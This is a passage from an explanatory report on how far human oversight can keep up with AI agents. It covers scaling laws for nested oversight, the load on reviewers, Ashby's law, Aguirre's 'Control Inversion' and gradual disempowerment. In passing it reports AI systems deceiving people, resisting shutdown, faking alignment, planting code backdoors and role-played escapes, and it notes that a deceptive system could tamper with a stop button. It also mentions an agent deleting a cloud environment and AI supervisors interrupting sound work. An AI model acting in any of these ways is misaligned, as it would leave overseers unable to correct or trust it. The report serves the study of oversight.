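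"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses its fitted lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and supervises a stronger one still. The process works only if every step succeeds. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, a point of general ability is worth a point in the game, and Guards have a 400-point advantage in the game over equally capable Houdinis. Oversight would then succeed 9% of the time with one step, 25% with two and 33% with four. With more than four steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If Guards had no advantage, one step would be best, with a success rate of about 1%.

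The table shows the predicted success rates for the four games when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first Guard and the number of steps is optimal.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one secret enemy in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find deliberate sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
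| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the others. It is more encouraging that more capable judges did better on the main set of questions, while more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the saboteurs more than the inspectors, mainly because stronger saboteurs wrote more programs that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

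The percentages are extrapolated from simple games between models available by early 2025, with no human players. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains. They also told the models to be deceptive, and models following that instruction may behave differently from a system with its own reasons to deceive.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a method with formal guarantees for supervising agents as they act. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested AI supervisors that watched other agents live and could intervene. The supervisors raised false alarms in 21 of the 149 runs (14%) that were succeeding without help, so they would interrupt a good deal of sound work. Bodkin and colleagues write that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Less formal help from AI is common, though.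 They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more and describes colleagues as increasingly dependent on the models "even to perceive the world".

### Who checks the assistants?

An AI assistant needs oversight too, and it may have the same blind spots as the agents it checks. Suppose the company adds a second filter, as good as the first, to check every action the first one clears. If the two make independent mistakes, together they miss about one fault every four working days instead of five a day, but they also send 47 requests an hour to a reviewer who can handle 30. If the second filter is a copy of the first, it flags nothing new, and five faults a day still get through.

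Telukunta and colleagues saw a difference of this kind when they used AI models to classify 62 incidents involving agents. Two differently worded prompts to one model produced a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.83, but the score fell to 0.64 when a model from another provider did the second classification. Comparing the model only with itself would have made the classifications seem more reliable than they were. Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different underlying models wherever a shared failure would be serious. This probably helps, but models from different companies may still have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

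Defenders of AI assistance reply that checking work can be much easier than doing it. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve but a minute to check. Wang and colleagues estimate that a few controls would reach most of the failed agent runs they studied. These include independent judges that read the evidence the agents ignored, and fresh checks of the agents' beliefs against the state of their environment. But noticing a problem isn't enough, since something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs and none of the responses removed the error.

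Checking work is easier than doing it, but how much easier depends on the task. Anyone can recalculate a customer's bill, but judging a business plan may take nearly as much knowledge as writing one. Checking is also harder when someone has planted a fault and hidden it, as in Backdoor Code.

Assistants are most useful when they return evidence that a person can verify. If an assistant reports that a particular charge and refund produce the wrong bill, the reviewer can rerun the calculation in seconds without trusting the assistant. The reviewer has no similarly quick way to check a report that the assistant looked and found nothing wrong.

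## How fast does oversight fall behind as AI systems grow?

Filters and AI assistants can multiply how much a reviewer can check, but each improvement is a one-time gain, while the work that needs checking keeps growing. If that work grows as fast as the world's capacity to run AI agents did in a recent year, it cancels a tenfold gain in about 18 months. The work can grow because agents make more decisions, interact more with one another, or make decisions that are harder to judge.

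### More decisions

Coverage falls as fast as the load outgrows review capacity. If the load grows at a rate γ and capacity stays the same, a one-off improvement that multiplies capacity by G buys a time of

ln(G)/γ

before coverage is back where it started.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year. If the load on the reviewer with 20 agents grows at the same pace, γ is ln 4.6, or 1.53 a year. The agents' 600 consequential actions an hour would become 2,760 after one year and about 12,700 after two, and coverage would fall from 5% to 1.1%, then to 0.24%.

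Hiring a second reviewer would delay the fall in coverage by 0.69/1.53 = 0.45 years, or about 5.5 months. A tenfold gain in capacity would delay it by about 18 months. Doubling the staff again would add another 5.5 months but require two new hires instead of one. To keep coverage at 5% by hiring alone, the company would need about five reviewers after one year, 21 after two and 97 after three.

Computing capacity is an imperfect measure of how many consequential decisions agents make. The index behind the estimate compares chips on raw speed, memory and communication between chips, but doesn't count actions (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI calculated that one set of chips running one model could produce 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a second if requests were short, but only 500 million if they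 were very long, as many agents' requests are. An agent that reads more files before each action uses more capacity without giving the reviewer more actions to check.

Some of the capacity to run AI agents may also stand idle. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. With the most capable models, agents running nonstop could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once. Li and Bye don't know whether there will be enough demand for all that work.

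Other measures give very different growth rates. Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch estimates that the number of tokens AI providers process grows roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. At the slow end, *Flow-by-Flow* cites a count showing 33.5% more mathematics preprints in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

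| Stand-in for the reviewer's load | Growth in a year | Time bought by doubling capacity | Time bought by a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics preprints | 1.3 times | 2.4 years | 8 years |
| Raw computing capacity | 2.6 times | 9 months | 29 months |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 times | 5.5 months | 18 months |
| Tokens processed | 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents | Doubling monthly | 1 month | 3.3 months |

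The fastest rates can't last. Monthly doubling would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year, and token use can't outgrow the supply of computing power for long unless AI companies switch to models that need less of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that growth in new computing capacity has already slowed. The amount added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant. A company planning its own oversight would do better to count the requests that reach its reviewers, since their workload may be growing at any of the rates in the table.

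### More interactions

When agents affect one another's work, the supervisor has to check their interactions as well as their separate actions. Twenty agents form 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs, and 40 agents form 780, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If the load depends on pairs, it grows at about twice the rate of the number of agents, and every improvement in oversight lasts half as long. If the number of agents grew 4.6-fold each year, adding a second reviewer would offset less than three months of growth.

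Most systems don't work this way, because most of their parts hardly affect one another. The American social scientist Herbert Simon called such systems nearly decomposable in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. Interactions within each part are strong, while those between parts are weak but not negligible. Simon's example was a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in a room soon reach almost the same temperature, but the rooms take much longer to even out. For an hour or so, an engineer can study one room and ignore the rest. Over several days the other rooms matter, but the engineer needs only an average temperature for each.

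A company can design its agents' work to have this structure. Suppose the 20 agents form five teams of four, and each team exchanges work with the others only through one shared interface, such as a database with strict rules about what may enter it. Each team contains six pairs of agents, so there are 30 links within teams and five to the interface, or 35 to watch. Forty agents in ten such teams have 70 links, so the load is proportional to the number of agents. If every team instead dealt directly with every other team, doubling the number of agents would raise the total from 40 links to 105. That is faster than proportional growth, but far slower than the rise from 190 to 780 when every agent deals with every other agent.

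Weak links also give the supervisor time. If teams combine their work only once a day, a fault that begins in the morning stays within one team until evening. But teams have to wait for one another's results and may duplicate work, and somebody has to maintain the interface.

Modular design works only if the company knows how its agents affect one another. A shared memory or AI model can link teams that look separate on the organization chart.

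Interactions can also make a single review longer. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a patent examiner who compares each claim in an application with each earlier document the application cites. Doubling both the claims and the documents quadruples the number of comparisons, but a count of applications wouldn't show this increase.

### Decisions that are harder to judge

Reviewers can fall behind even when the number of independent decisions stays fixed, if agents take on work that people find difficult to check. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory of this problem by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) The cost of automation falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate.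 Human time, human experience and the wait for feedback limit how far the cost of verification can fall. For example, nobody can quickly confirm that an agent's ten-year investment plan was a good one.

The two costs divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
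| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As automation gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Those that people can't afford to verify enter the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues use the term "measurability gap" for the growing difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check. They point out that the first popular AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, where a user can judge the result in seconds. Agents are now moving on to longer tasks with higher stakes.

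The gap can widen even if verification never gets more expensive, because the incentive to skip it grows as agents get cheaper. Suppose a two-minute review costs $2 in reviewer time and each agent action also costs $2. A competitor that skips review can run twice as many actions for the same money as a company that reviews every action. If the agent's cost falls to 20 cents per action, the competitor can run 11 times as many, and at 2 cents, about 100 times as many.

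According to Catalini and colleagues, deploying unverified agents then becomes rational for each company, because the company keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. They expect the supply of capable reviewers to shrink at the same time. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating entry-level jobs leaves fewer people who can later check the machines. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They use the term "Codifier's Curse" for a second problem, in which experienced staff turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

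The argument is theoretical, and much of it depends on the assumption that human limits keep verification laborious. People can only do so much reading and thinking, but a given check can come to require less of both. For example, if a proof is written in a suitable formal language, software can check every step, and a mathematician who would have needed weeks to read it only has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. There is no comparable method for checking a business plan.

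The other assumptions could also change. Liability rules could make companies pay for the harm their unverified agents cause, which would reduce the reward for skipping review. Trainees could practise on simulated cases instead of the routine work they used to learn from. Catalini and colleagues recommend both measures, along with better tools for observing agents, and don't regard the loss of oversight as inevitable. Their forecast is best read as what happens if companies invest heavily in AI agents and much less in checking them.

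### Buying time or slowing the growth

*Flow-by-Flow* distinguishes measures that change the level of load or capacity from measures that change how fast the load grows. Hiring, training and better tools raise capacity, while a stricter rule about what needs review cuts the load once. If the load keeps compounding and capacity grows only by a fixed amount each year, these measures only delay when the load exceeds capacity.

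Suppose a company has 20 times the review capacity it needs, and its load grows 4.6-fold a year. It would run out of spare capacity after about two years. Doubling the reviewers would add 5.5 months. Halving the growth rate γ would add about two years, because it doubles the time until spare capacity runs out.

Steady hiring adds little time when load grows quickly. A company with twice the oversight capacity it needs would run out of spare capacity after 5.5 months. Steadily adding 15% of the original team each year would delay this by about two and a half weeks. If load grew by only 30% a year, the same hiring would extend the time before capacity ran out from 2.6 years to about 4.7.

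The simplest way to slow the growth is to limit how many items each person or organization may submit for review, but submitters can respond by putting more into each item. After the European Patent Office introduced a fee for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims while keeping the breadth of their protection. If a company limited its agents to 30 approval requests an hour, the agents might combine a dozen changes into one request.

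*Flow-by-Flow* therefore proposes limiting the use of review capacity by making some submitters wait. Software counts features of each submission, such as its length and number of claims, and compares them with the median in its field. Only submitters whose score is above a threshold have to wait. The paper proposes waiting instead of a fee because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people. In its illustration, a submission with eight times the threshold score requires 16 hours of waiting at an office that checks the person's identity. Somebody would have to wait separately for each such application, even if an AI system wrote 100,000 of them almost for free.

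The paper doesn't recommend waiting rooms in practice, partly because they would be hard on people with disabilities and those who live far away. Waiting would also do little to deter valuable submissions. If a submission were worth $10,000 and the person waiting cost $30 an hour, the wait would have to exceed 330 hours to make it unprofitable. Inside a company, managers could try a milder version by giving each team a weekly allowance of reviewer time, so that a team whose agents send long, confusing requests uses up its allowance sooner.

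In a simulation, capacity ran out after a median of five years with stronger supervision alone and eight years with this design, which combines the limit and the price. With the price but no limit, the median gain was one year. If submitters learned to evade the price within about six years, the design outlasted stronger supervision in fewer than half of the runs. The simulation used assumed ranges for growth and evasion because nobody has tried the design.

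The simulation's results depend especially on the assumption that the work per submission grows by 10% to 40% a year, and there is no direct evidence for that range. With zero growth, a limit on submissions was enough to keep the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years. Institutions could find out whether their work per submission is growing by recording how long each review takes.

Limits on agents' requests protect the quality of the reviews people carry out, but leave more and more work waiting or refused. By year ten of the simulation, the median share of demand that exceeded capacity was 82% with stronger supervision alone and 50% with the full design. By year 20, it was over 90% in both cases. A company that sets such limits must also be willing to limit what its agents do.

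### What would reverse the trend

Oversight would stop falling behind if review capacity grew as fast as the load. Even a near match would help a great deal, because a one-time improvement gains more time when the two growth rates are closer. If the load grew 4.6-fold a year and capacity grew fourfold, doubling capacity once would gain five years, compared with 5.5 months if capacity were otherwise fixed.

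The number of human reviewers can't grow at that pace, but the number of AI assistants might, since they run on the same chips as the agents. If a company reserved a tenth of its computing power for checking, it would have more checking capacity whenever it had more agents. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that somebody must verify the AI checkers, and that any chain of checkers ends with a person whose time is limited.

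People don't have to repeat every check, however. If a reviewer who recognizes every fault finds none in 3,000 random samples of approved actions, the fault rate is probably below 0.1%, whether the agents took 50,000 actions or 5 million. But a rate of 0.1% means 50 faults in 50,000 actions and 5,000 in 5 million. To keep the total below 50 in 5 million actions, the company has to show that the rate is 100 times lower, which takes about 100 times as many samples. So sampling can keep up with growth only if the company cares more about the rate of faults than their number.

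Falling fault rates could also reverse the trend. If the number of actions grows 4.6-fold each year, the fault rate would have to fall by 78% a year to keep the number of faults constant. For the 20 agents, it would have to fall from 2% to 0.43% in the first year. A smaller improvement can leave people worse off. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications to a regulator while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

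Coverage would still fall as agents became more reliable, but each unread action would matter less, unless companies responded by giving the agents access to more important systems. Suppose the fault rate falls by 80% a year, slightly more than needed to keep the number of faults from rising, but the agents' greater access doubles the damage from the average fault. In the first year, the number of faults would fall by 8%, but the total damage would rise by 84%.

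## Do these limits show that people must lose control of AI-run systems?

These limits show that people can't check everything a large group of fast AI systems does, and that some corrections will arrive too late. Concluding that people must lose control requires a further assumption about how closely a supervisor has to match the system.

The simplest form of the argument runs as follows:

1. AI-run systems gain variety and speed without limit.
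2. Human variety and speed are nearly fixed.
3. A regulator must match the variety and speed of whatever it regulates.
4. Human control must therefore fail sooner or later.

For this argument, AI systems only have to grow far beyond what people can follow, not without limit. The reviewer's 20 agents already take 20 times as many actions as one person can read, and an individual's capacity is close to fixed. The weak point is the idea that a regulator must match the system. Ashby's law supports this only for differences that affect the goal and that nothing else absorbs.

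Taken literally, the matching requirement would also mean that nobody has ever controlled anything complicated. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) accept in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that absolute control is impossible, partly because no system has enough variety to counteract every possible disturbance, but they don't conclude that control is an illusion. A shepherd with a dog, for example, can control where a flock goes without directing each sheep.

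### Two stronger versions

A more careful version of the argument assumes that the AI system wants people to be in charge, reports truthfully, recognises every potential problem and asks a person whenever it is unsure what people would want. As the system grows, it asks more questions, but people answer them no faster. If the 20 agents asked about one action in 20, the reviewer would get 30 questions an hour and could not answer any more than that. If the agents' activity grew 4.6-fold, the reviewer would get 138 questions an hour, and most would go unanswered.

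People could keep up with a growing AI-run system if they found a way to think faster, if the number of important questions stayed roughly constant, or if they could explain what they want once and for all, so that the questions eventually stopped. Ashby's law allows for all three possibilities but doesn't make any of them likely.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* suggests that such systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and form groups much larger and more effective than human ones.

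Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) asks readers to imagine a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of his rapidly expanding company. While he sleeps for eight hours, more than two weeks pass at the company. If he thinks about a question for ten minutes, his staff wait over eight hours for the answer. He can lose control even if nobody rebels. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well, but they develop ways to work around him so that the company can run at its own pace.

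Aguirre makes the same point about a single mind in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025). He imagines an employee who thinks a thousand times faster than his employer and is told to invent a fusion reactor. If the employee had to ask whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, he would wait hours or days for an answer, so even a loyal employee would probably decide without asking.

*Control Inversion* defines meaningful human control by five properties. The table applies the executive's 50-fold disadvantage to each, assuming the AI system cooperates.

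| Property | What a person has to do | Effect of a system 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Understand what the system is doing and why | Possible only through summaries |
| Goal modification | Give the system new aims | Possible, but each hour of deliberation gives the system 50 hours to pursue the old aims |
| Behavioural boundaries | Set limits in advance | Possible if people can foresee what to limit |
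| Decision override | Reverse or block single decisions | Possible only if the system waits or the decision is easy to undo |
| Emergency shutdown | Notice a danger and stop the system | Possible, but a ten-minute response allows over eight hours of further work |

Speed alone therefore does the most damage to people's understanding and their power to override single decisions. It weakens the other three properties but doesn't eliminate them. Aguirre's argument also depends on superintelligence being deeper and more complex than human thought, so that people wouldn't know which limits to set or what a summary had left out.

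Whether people lose control also depends on whether the AI system works against them. Aguirre argues that control is inherently adversarial and that people would lose a contest with a faster and more strategic opponent. He cites AI systems that have already deceived people, resisted shutdown or pretended to share their developers' aims. This worry is serious, but it is separate from the limit on variety. Ashby's regulator always sees which move the disturbance has made, while a deceptive system can hide its move or tamper with the stop button, so even a reviewer with plenty of time could lose to it.

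*Control Inversion* does not claim that controlling superintelligence is strictly impossible. It says developers might in theory build a controllable superintelligence from formally verified systems (those with mathematical proofs about their behaviour) if they worked with extreme care and expanded its abilities gradually. It describes this approach as almost the opposite of current practice.

### Coarse goals

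People need much less variety to steer a system towards a coarse goal than to direct every action it takes. In Chin and colleagues' example, a delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time, while its drivers decide how to drive. The company doesn't need to choose when they change gear to get the outcome it cares about.

Voters have even less direct influence over details. Someone who chooses among four parties every four years sends at most two bits of information per election, yet their votes help determine what governments do between elections. Most boards of directors couldn't do their employees' jobs, but they can replace a chief executive whose results disappoint them.

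The usual reply is that coarse goals are easy to satisfy in the wrong way. If the delivery company pays a bonus for each barcode scanned at the right address, a driver can scan the parcel and keep it. Wells Fargo, an American bank, rewarded staff for the number of accounts each customer opened, and staff created fake ones. A more inventive agent would find more of these tricks. Some coarse goals are also hard to check. For example, people could argue for years about how to measure whether an AI-run economy has made people better off.

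The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who are aligned with ants. These humans help with things that ants can understand, such as building bridges and defending the nest, and as a result they never investigate the world scientifically. Conitzer worries that people's concepts might likewise be too limited for them to give a superintelligence useful guidance. But the ants in his example still get the help they want, so it shows that people could miss opportunities they can't imagine, which is different from losing control of the things they already care about.

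The comparison with firms and governments also has limits. Officials respond to voters partly because they want to be re-elected, and employees can lose their wages or go to prison. Both work at roughly the same speed as the people above them, and colleagues may report them. Much of the control that voters and boards have depends on these conditions, so two bits every four years might achieve very little with an AI system to which they didn't apply. Aguirre's slow executive illustrates what happens when one of them, similar speed, no longer holds.

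### People with tools and institutions

The second premise treats the regulator as an unaided human mind, but overseers also have tools and staff. These can grow, and the gain in the CASE inequality reflects this. The Apollo programme employed up to 400,000 people. No one person could have followed all their work, but the United States still achieved the goal it had set itself of landing on the Moon.

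Some tools, such as a spending cap that agents can't get around, don't have to be intelligent. But to supervise anything that takes judgement, people would need AI systems nearly as fast and capable as the agents themselves. Control would then depend on those supervising systems sharing people's aims. Relying on them therefore only moves the alignment problem from the agents to the supervising systems, though a narrow checking tool may be easier to test than a general agent.

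Tools can also weaken the people who use them. Chin and colleagues describe randomised trials in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the problems in the test part of a fractions task, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. At a larger scale, the payments company Klarna shrank its workforce and credited AI chatbots, but later said it had gone too far and resumed hiring. An overseer who depends on an assistant may gain capacity overall but lose the ability to notice when the assistant is wrong.

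### Agents that share people's aims

The first premise covers everything an AI system can do, but a regulator only has to counteract disturbances. If the 20 agents always did what their company would want, they could take 600 actions an hour or 6 million without giving the reviewer anything to correct. They could also remove disturbances from elsewhere, for example by catching a supplier's mistakes.

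A comment on the forum post *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* contends that alignment can't solve the problem because the AI faces a variety gap of its own. The AI has finite hardware, and the world contains more interactions than it can measure or model, so it couldn't keep all its effects within the bounds people want. This argument repeats the mistake of requiring a controller to match the full variety of what it controls. An aligned AI would need to notice and correct only the effects that matter, as a careful person does, and it could avoid actions whose effects it couldn't predict. The comment does identify a real danger for a system that changes the world quickly in ways nobody has seen before.

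The limits on oversight also apply to establishing that the agents are aligned. Random checks are a poor guide to very rare disasters and to agents that can detect a test, so people would have to rely on other evidence, such as how developers trained the system or what they can learn from its internal workings.

### Would control over an aligned superintelligence mean anything?

Aguirre claims that even perfect alignment wouldn't preserve human control, because the differences in speed, complexity and depth between people and superintelligence would make control either impossible or meaningless. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he distinguishes being safe from being in control. Parents try to keep their children safe, but the children don't control them. A chief executive can control employees who disagree with him about almost everything. Aguirre expects people to be more like a fern trying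 to control General Motors, so he thinks human survival would probably depend on alignment.

Whether he is right depends on what control means. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway.

An aligned superintelligence might work out what was good for people and provide it whatever they said. People would then be safe and perhaps happy, but not in control, which supports Aguirre. But the superintelligence might instead ask people what they wanted, act on their answer and change course when they changed their minds. Their choices would then affect what it did even if they couldn't follow any of its work, just as a patient controls whether to have an operation without understanding every movement of the surgeon's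 hands.

The patient still needs an honest account of the options, and Aguirre's objection is strongest on this point. A much more capable mind might choose which options to present and predict the effect of each explanation. Even with good intentions, it could largely determine the answer by how it framed the question. Channel-capacity models don't address this because they measure how much information reaches a person, not who chose that information.

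### Four ways to lose control

Chin and colleagues use their definition to move attention from what AI systems can do to what people can no longer do. They list four requirements for control, and people can lose some control when any of them fails:

- **Setting goals.** People must be able to choose goals and to revise them when circumstances change.
- **A working control loop.** Somebody or something has to observe the situation, decide what to do and act.
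- **Requisite variety.** The available responses must be powerful, varied and fast enough.
- **Alignment of the parts.** Staff, departments and machines must pursue aims that contribute to the overall goal, or at least don't undermine it.

Most of this report's models concern the control loop and requisite variety, but a reviewer with enough time to review every action could still fail because the company had chosen a bad goal or couldn't abandon an old one.

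Chin and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. In 2014 Switzerland had fighter jets, but its air force operated only during business hours, so it had to call on France and Italy when an incident occurred outside them. A reviewer may likewise have a stop button and permission to use it, but never press it because each interruption costs the company money and annoys a manager. Giving the reviewer more controls would raise intrinsic variety but not effective variety.

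This distinction can either weaken or strengthen the argument that people must lose control. People with too little effective variety might recover some of it by changing rules or incentives, which is much easier than making human brains faster. But an overseer who seems to have enough responses available may have far less control than their number suggests.

Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose part of their control to AI systems far below superintelligence, and already have. In December 2025, an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote an environment in Amazon's cloud service, which led to an outage of more than 13 hours. People can also lose control without a machine taking charge. Fake evidence that is easy to generate and hard to disprove can overwhelm a court, and poor papers can overwhelm the moderators of a scientific archive. One archive responded by accepting computer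 science review articles only after peer review, which restored some control but excluded some honest authors.

People can lose control of part of a system and still control the whole. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. An organisation that tolerates small failures may likewise look robust until one more failure takes it past a limit that nobody was monitoring.

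The definition is broad enough to cover a skidding lorry, a deadlocked parliament and a person in a coma, so partial loss of control is unsurprisingly common and old. This is not evidence of how likely a large or permanent loss is. Loss of control also need not happen to all of humanity at a single moment, since people can lose control over one goal while keeping it over others, and one group can lose control while another gains it. Several groups can also lose control together. Three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so one failure could affect many customers at once.

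### Losing influence gradually

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", a form of this process that could be very hard to reverse. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, small steps in the adoption of AI could leave people unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The economy, culture and states could each drift away from human preferences because of the incentives they face, without any AI system seizing power.

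Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work and most of the fighting, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Voters might keep their formal rights for a while, but they would have lost much of the leverage that makes those rights hard to take away.

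A capacity model captures some of this, because each organisation has a reason to delegate a little further as coverage falls and delays become more damaging. The staff of Aguirre's slow executive similarly bypass him.

The model mainly leaves out why anyone would act on a correction. In the equation for delayed control, people's corrections have a strength k, which has to exceed the error growth rate g even when there is no delay. Engineers usually treat k as a property of the equipment, but in a society it depends on people's bargaining power. For example, a harmful trend that would grow by 7% a year if nobody opposed it will shrink if public pressure reduces it by 10% a year. If people's bargaining power halves, the pressure reduces it by only 5% a year and the trend grows, even though people see the problem just as clearly and object just as quickly.

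For example, a strike stops a company if the strikers do all of its work, but if they do a twentieth of it and machines do the rest, the company can probably wait for them to give up. The strikers' message contains the same one bit of information in both cases. More reviewers, better summaries and faster alarms wouldn't restore their influence, because the company has already understood the message.

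Losing influence doesn't always make people worse off. European aristocrats lost much of their political power as industry grew, but industry also made their countries richer, and many aristocratic families shared in the gains. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because they still lived in societies that were run by humans and depended on human work. People who had lost their economic role to AI would have to rely on property, law or the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

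The remedies that Chin and colleagues attribute to Kulveit's group are therefore mostly about power. They include measuring how much influence people have lost, preventing AI systems from gaining too much, and strengthening human influence directly. For instance, a company could require a person's signature on every large payment so that its agents couldn't work around its managers. The company would then still need people even after its agents could do the work without them. But the rule would also slow the company down, so managers would be tempted to drop it unless their competitors had to follow it too.
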